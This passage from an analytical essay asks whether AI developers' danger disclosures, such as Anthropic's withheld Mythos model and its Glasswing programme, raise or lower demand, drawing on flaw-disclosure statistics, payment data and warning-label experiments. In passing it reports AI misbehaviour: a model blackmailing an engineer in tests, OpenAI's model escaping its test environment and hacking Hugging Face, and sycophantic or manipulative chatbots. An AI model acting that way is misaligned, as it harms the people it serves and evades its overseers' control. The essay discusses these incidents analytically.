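Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the withheld Mythos model, is the case closest to the demand claim. Mosk (2026) sets out the terms in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* The 12 launch partners were Anthropic and 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that maintain critical software. IBM announced in May that it had joined, and on 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

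Much of the early use was free. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. If only the first 50 or so organisations had shared the credits, each would have received an average of about $2 million. A company's use of free credits shows that it finds the model worth its engineers' time, but not how much it would pay. Even if customers had paid for all $100 million of use in a single quarter, the total would have been less than 1 percent of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue.

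Membership roughly quadrupled in two months, which could reflect strong demand or a planned expansion in stages. Anthropic chose the members, so the number admitted does not show how many organisations asked to join, how many refused, or how many would have joined at full price.

Alarm is most likely to have created demand among banks. American officials called bankers to an emergency meeting about Mythos, and the Governor of the Bank of England said the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open". A bank whose regulator is worried about a threat has good reason to ask for the best available defence, whatever it thinks of Anthropic's publicity. The regulators were relaying a danger that Anthropic had reported, so any later purchases from Anthropic would support the claim that alarm creates demand.

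The launch partners are weaker evidence for the claim. Many had been using Mythos for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April, so press coverage cannot have persuaded them to start. Anthropic may have told them privately about the same dangers, but it must also have shown them what the model could do, and they could try it on their own code.

### What the partners did with it

Mosk used public records of software flaws to measure whether access to the model made a difference. A published flaw normally receives a standard identifier with a date, the product affected and a severity score. Mosk compared the 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on each side of the launch. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so the Chinese firms could not join.

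This design, called difference-in-differences, asks how much more the first group changed than the second. Mosk fitted the equation

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access

where *N* is the number of flaws in a firm's products published that month. The firm effect absorbs permanent differences, such as Microsoft having far more software than a maker of routers. The month effect absorbs anything that changed for everyone. The remaining term, *β*, came to 0.784, and since *e*^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by roughly 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms. That is about 36 more flaws a month for a firm that had averaged 29.

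Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and the firms took no longer than before to fix flaws that others reported to them. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change, so the share exploited fell. Mosk also repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect, which makes it less likely that the Glasswing firms were already following a different trend before the launch.

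Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison, though. They disclose far fewer flaws and follow Chinese rules that restrict what they can share abroad. Many also had weaker AI tools, so the estimate does not show how much better Mythos was than other models that American companies could buy. Mosk's second comparison is more useful for that, because it sets the Glasswing firms against 26 large companies outside China, which could use the best models on public sale. The increase was only about 40 percent in this comparison, and by the usual test it was significant only at the 10 percent level. Mosk had to end the comparison in May, before the June expansion, which left two months of data after the launch. Some of the 26 may also have been among the unnamed organisations that Anthropic admitted in April, which would make the gap look smaller than it was.

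Published flaws found by the Glasswing firms' own teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32, but this explains only about a third of the total rise. Reports from outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos, roughly tripled, and most of that increase came from people with no recorded finds in 2024. These newcomers may have been using other AI tools, and the excitement over Mythos may have encouraged them to look. The total rise therefore probably overstates Mythos's own contribution. The eightfold rise in internal finds is better evidence, although companies may also have become more willing to credit their own staff.

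Public records also omit unpublished flaws. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms. Both numbers could be right, because most of the 10,000 were still unpublished and the count may cover organisations outside Mosk's sample.

The Glasswing partners used the model heavily, which they would have had little reason to do if they had joined only out of fear or for prestige. The simplest explanation of their interest is that the tool evidently worked and they wanted it. Alarm could also have been a motive, since a company afraid of attackers with similar models would want a good tool too, but the warning is less necessary to explain their interest.

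### Does care sell, or danger?

Daniela Amodei's crash-test comparison implies that buyers reward companies for being careful, and her company, Anthropic, puts its commitment to "safety and responsibility" on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It also warned investors that its views on safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to a risk factor quoted in Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026).

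A frank system card could attract business customers because it shows that the developer is careful or, in Metzger's view, because the danger itself attracts buyers. The two explanations lead to different predictions when a disclosure shows carelessness, as Anthropic's August report of the lapsed bioweapon filters and its October report of Claude's actions on real websites did. If customers are attracted by care, these reports should have hurt sales, and Anthropic should have recovered only by showing that it had fixed the faults.

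Adoption did not fall after either report. Anthropic's share rose by 0.3 percentage points in August and 1.1 in October. This is a problem for both claims, because it suggests that most business buyers were not paying attention to disclosures. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, which discloses less than Anthropic, grew fastest in October. The share of businesses paying it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in a month. Kharazian attributed the rise to its coding tool, a popular AI agent and plentiful computing capacity.

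### The reasons buyers give

Ramp's accounts of why businesses might leave Anthropic have little to do with safety. In May, a month after the Mythos launch, Ramp listed the main threats to Anthropic's lead. Anthropic earns more when customers use expensive models, and Uber's technology chief had said the company had already used up its AI budget for 2026. Customers were complaining of outages, rate limits and worse results. A recent update had also tripled the cost of requests that included an image. The list did not include blackmail, escapes from test environments or hacking. In the summer, some businesses told Ramp they had made cheaper models the default for their staff.

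Many of Anthropic's business customers could easily have switched to OpenAI if a disclosure had worried them. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 52 percent of the businesses paying Anthropic or OpenAI paid both. Together with the April adoption rates, this implies that about two-thirds of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. They could have moved their work immediately without cancelling anything, and Ramp would still have counted them as Anthropic's customers.

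Payment records are also a poor way to find companies that were put off by a disclosure. A hospital's lawyers might read about a model that threatened an engineer and advise against buying it. A bank might wait a year to see whether the fault returned. Ramp would have no payments from either to count, and Kharazian could not ask them why they left because they had never been customers. Finding such companies would take a survey of those that considered Claude and turned it down, asking what they had read.

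## Experiments on whether warnings attract or deter users

Payment records cannot show what a customer would have done without a warning. An experiment supplies the missing comparison, although no developer can run one with a real system card. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, offer both the same product, and show the warning to only one group. In the sum *R* = *M* + *D* + *O* from the first section, both groups see the same model (*M*) and the same news (*O*). The difference between their average reactions is therefore *D*, the effect of the warning, plus an error that shrinks as the groups grow.

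Researchers often report the difference between warned and unwarned groups as *d*, the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If a warning lowers trust by *d* = −0.15, a randomly chosen person from the warned group would be less trusting than one from the unwarned group about 54 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if the warning had no effect. At *d* = −0.84, it would be about 72 percent.

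Both groups in these experiments have the product in front of them, so the researchers cannot measure how a frightening story affects somebody who had never heard of Claude.

### Labels that describe a chatbot's faults

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to talk about a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI. A third saw a banner warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

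The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. The warning about flattery lowered trust in the chatbot's morals (*d* = −0.18), trust in its performance (−0.11), and people's stated likelihood of using it again (−0.15). Adding the sentence about harm did not reduce that likelihood any further (−0.11). Neither warning reliably changed how far the chatbot swayed people about their quarrel or how understood it made them feel. Participants paid nothing to use the chatbot, though, and their answers on a seven-point scale about using it again are a weak guide to whether customers would cancel a subscription.

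A more specific accusation lowered people's opinion of the AI more. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested the effect of telling some participants that an AI had used manipulative tactics on them. They rated its good intentions at 3.51 on average, against 5.02 among those who were not told (*d* = −0.84). They also rated it as less ethical (by 0.85), less reliable (by 0.78) and less capable (by 0.52).

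The fall in perceived ability matters most for the claim that warnings raise demand. Participants thought the AI less capable after learning that it had manipulated them. Manipulation takes some skill, so they could have seen it as a sign of intelligence, which might have raised demand. However, they had just been its targets, and people reading about misconduct towards a fictional engineer might be more impressed and less offended.

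In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) studied warnings in ordinary use by giving 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension that checked each answer for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. The extension recorded problems silently for a week, then displayed them for a second week, when it flagged about 44 percent of answers. Overall trust in chatbots barely changed, from 3.27 to 3.20 on a five-point scale, and the difference could easily be chance. Ratings of how often chatbots are correct fell from 4.07 to 3.87, which was statistically significant. Some users said that answers without a flag now seemed safer to them, which may have offset the suspicion that the flags created.

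The extension logged 10 percent more answers in the second week than in the first, but this is weak evidence that warnings don't deter users. The researchers paid a bonus for feedback on at least 25 flags, which gave participants a reason to keep chatting. The study also had no control group, and everyone went through the same two weeks in the same order, so the effect of the flags can't be separated from anything else that changed between the weeks.

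People also have to notice a warning and remember it. In an experiment with about 1,500 people, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. The disclosure appeared immediately before the chat, but only 79 percent of those shown it remembered it at the end. Of those shown no label, 29.5 percent wrongly remembered one saying the chatbot was AI. A survey asking companies which system cards had put them off Claude would have to allow for both kinds of error.

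### Choosing between good and bad systems

Warnings may also affect which AI people choose, not only how much they use it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested this with an artificial market. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions about whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, and they earned money for correct answers. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time, but some systems were "lemons", the economists' word for goods with hidden defects, and were right 15 percent of the time.

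Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's score on an accuracy test, which exposed two-thirds of the lemons, while the remaining third scored as well as good systems. When six of the ten systems were lemons, the scores changed whether it made sense to use a system. The researchers expected an unaided person to be right 55 percent of the time. A system picked at random from all ten would be right 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 15 = 45 percent of the time, so it was better not to use one. Four of the six systems with high scores were good, so one picked at random from those six would be right 65 percent of the time.

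The scores steered people away from bad systems, or "lemons". With three lemons in ten, the share of delegated decisions that went to a lemon fell from 32.1 to 5.5 percent. With six in ten it fell from 56.6 to 34.6 percent, and with nine in ten only from 92.2 to 84.5 percent. But the scores did not detectably change how many decisions people delegated, though with only 50 people in each of these groups, the researchers could have missed a moderate change. Another 30 participants in the market with nine lemons received full information, which let them identify the one good system with certainty, and they still kept 42 percent of the decisions for themselves.

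If real customers behave like this, honest information about defects moves business to suppliers whose products turn out to be sound, without enlarging the market. Anthropic's position is different because it publishes its own faults while rivals publish less about theirs, and a buyer cannot tell whether a rival reports fewer faults because its model is safer or because its report is less thorough. Economists have argued that silence should count against a seller, since any seller with good news would reveal it, but Erlei and colleagues point out that in practice sellers disclose selectively and hide unfavourable information.

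Buyers value information they can rely on. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which 610 people could use a helpful AI at a simulated online shop if they shared personal data that might leak. On average, they then offered more than the theoretically optimal amount for a label that would reveal without error whether future AI systems handled data safely. The paper concludes that verified disclosures need not put a company at a competitive disadvantage. This supports the version of the demand claim that relies on trust, but only for verified disclosures. A system card written by the seller is not a perfect label, though outside reviews such as METR's bring it closer.

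### Telling people that AI is powerful

All these warnings concerned flaws. The American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as “Better than Humans”* summarises four experiments that come closer to testing how people react to AI's capabilities. Presenting AI as better than humans made consumers see it as a threat to humanity and rate the brand lower. The reaction was strongest among people already anxious about AI, while those with little anxiety were neutral. If power were attractive in itself, the calmer group should have liked the brand more. However, a boast about outperforming people isn't a warning, and a company that admits a danger may earn some credit for candour.

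Even the term "artificial intelligence" once deterred buyers. In 2024, researchers led by a team at Washington State University showed more than 1,000 American adults descriptions of products such as smart televisions, which were identical except that some included the term. Their paper, *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions*, reported that it made people less willing to buy in all eight product categories, especially for risky purchases such as medical devices. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly, and the result is now dated because far more people have since used AI. It also may not apply to chatbots, because people shopping for one already know it is AI.

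A message can nevertheless make AI seem more capable. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), 470 people watched either no video or a short one presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models had capacities such as memory and intentions. A story about a model that schemes to save itself might have the same effect, since it also portrays the model as having intentions. The researchers did not test such a story, and believing that a chatbot has intentions does not necessarily make people want to pay for it.

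Experiments with longer texts about danger, which resemble news stories more than banners do, have mostly measured fear. SciTechDaily reported a University of Zurich experiment in which reading about existential threats from AI made participants more afraid of them, although they still worried much more about present problems such as bias and job losses.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes American focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts arguing for AI regulation. The July 2026 script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which did not convince the conservatives. In August the firm replaced the warnings with an actual incident in which OpenAI's model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Many participants were horrified, and catastrophic risks now seemed plausible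 to them.

Most participants had never heard of the Hugging Face incident, weeks after it happened, so a story that dominates the AI press can evidently go unnoticed by most of the public. The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds and did not assign participants at random, so the incident may not explain all of the difference between rounds. Horror and support for regulation are also poor proxies for sales, and the firm did not ask participants whether they would now use ChatGPT more or less.

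### Warnings that sell after a delay

The best experimental support for the demand claim comes from research on cigarettes and medicines. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013) showed people in Israel an advertisement with or without a warning. In one study, 71 smokers could order a new brand of cigarettes for delivery within 24 hours or in three months. In another, 74 women could order an artificial sweetener immediately after seeing the advertisement or two weeks later. In a third, 76 men rated a hair-loss drug on a seven-point scale, immediately or after two weeks.

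| Average per person | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette packs ordered, delivery within 24 hours | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Cigarette packs ordered, delivery in three months | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| Sweetener packages ordered immediately | 5.50 | 0.33 |
| Sweetener packages ordered two weeks later | 0.80 | 2.92 |
| Rating of hair-loss drug immediately | 4.29 | 3.17 |
| Rating of hair-loss drug two weeks later | 3.35 | 4.94 |

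In every case the warning reduced the product's appeal at first and increased it after a delay. The researchers' explanation is that a warning tells people about a drawback but also makes the advertisement look more honest because it gives both sides. With distance in time, details such as side effects become less prominent, while the general impression of honesty remains. The hair-loss study supports this. Immediately after the advertisement, both groups found it about equally trustworthy, but two weeks later the warned group rated its trustworthiness 4.88 and the other group 3.35.

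The samples are very small. The averages for delayed cigarettes imply that 19 people who saw the warning ordered 98 packs in total, and 15 people who did not see it ordered 13. The orders varied so much that a few heavy smokers could account for much of the difference. With about 17 people per group, a study has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is nearly a full standard deviation or larger, and small studies that do find an effect tend to overestimate its size.

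Even taken at face value, the figures do not show that warnings always increase sales. If half of the customers bought immediately and half after the delay, the warning would raise average cigarette orders from 1.94 packs to 2.96 but cut average sweetener orders from 3.15 packages to 1.63. Whether a warning increases sales depends on how many customers wait.

That makes the result more relevant to AI than it first appears, because a large company may take months to choose a supplier. By the time it signs, its managers might remember Anthropic's frankness but forget the dangers it disclosed. But the company also spends those months testing the product and having lawyers read the documents, which would remind managers of the details. A tendency to blackmail is also a more serious flaw in an assistant that reads the company's email than a side effect is in a drug that somebody already wants.

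The effect might also be stronger for Anthropic's warnings because its readers have better reason to believe they are voluntary. The researchers tried to test whether a voluntary warning works better than a compulsory one, but most participants did not believe any company would warn them voluntarily. In *Warnings About Risky Side Effects Can Boost Sales*, Carmon extended the argument to investments, suggesting that disclosing risks could make people more likely to buy, depending on timing. This is a prediction, since the published studies did not include an investment.

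### Forbidden products

Critics who think withholding Mythos made people want it are relying on a different effect, the appeal of forbidden fruit. Psychologists suggest that people may resent losing a freedom and want the forbidden thing to restore it, or may simply value whatever is hard to get. In 1996 Brad Bushman and Angela Stack gave 360 college students descriptions of twelve invented films, some with warning labels, and the labels made the films more attractive.

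In *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (2012), Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof suspected that the effect came from how researchers had presented the films. Bushman and Stack described each film in a single paragraph and printed the warnings in capital letters between asterisks. Gosselt and colleagues instead showed 657 Dutch schoolchildren real DVD and game covers, with age and content symbols at their normal size. The symbols did not make the products more attractive. An earlier experiment with real album covers had found that a "Parental Advisory" label made albums less appealing.

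A headline calling an AI model too dangerous to release is closer to the 1996 materials, because it gives a prominent warning and little information about the product. The effect is therefore most plausible for people who cannot try the model, as almost nobody could with Mythos in April 2026. A free trial gives customers the equivalent of the full cover. When Fable 5 returned to sale after its government shutdown, most businesses bought something cheaper because of the price.

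Age and sex matter too. A review of the earlier experiments, summarised by Gosselt and colleagues, found an average effect size of 0.25 among males and 0.003 among females. The appeal of restricted products rose until about age 22 and then declined, and most people who choose software for a company are older than that. Bushman found the effect again in 2006 among 900 people aged 9 to 77, but with the same bare descriptions and emphatic labels. The labels on those films also warned of things that many viewers wanted, such as violence. An accountant has no similar reason to want a model that can break into computers, though a security team does.

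### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have shown people a frontier developer's findings about its model's dangers and then measured how capable they thought the model was, how much they trusted the company, or how much they would pay.

Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. One group could read an ordinary product description, and a second the same description with the model's ability to find software flaws added as a selling point. A third could read about that ability as a danger, and a fourth about a misbehaviour finding such as the blackmail test. Each person would then choose between a month's subscription and various sums of money, so that choosing the subscription meant giving up money. Because of the cigarette and sweetener results, half of each group should choose immediately and half two weeks later.

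Detecting an effect as small as *d* = 0.15 takes about 700 people per group, the number that Ibrahim and colleagues recruited, or 5,600 across all eight groups. At the $12 an hour that Ibrahim and colleagues paid, ten minutes from each person would cost about $11,000, not including the subscriptions and the recruitment site's fees. An AI developer could run the same experiment for less by varying the text on its own sign-up page.

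Such an experiment would still recruit individuals, while most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Researchers would struggle to find 700 purchasing managers for each group. A manager answering alone in ten minutes would also skip the trials and legal review that can shape a company's purchase, and wouldn't hear from colleagues who already prefer Claude.
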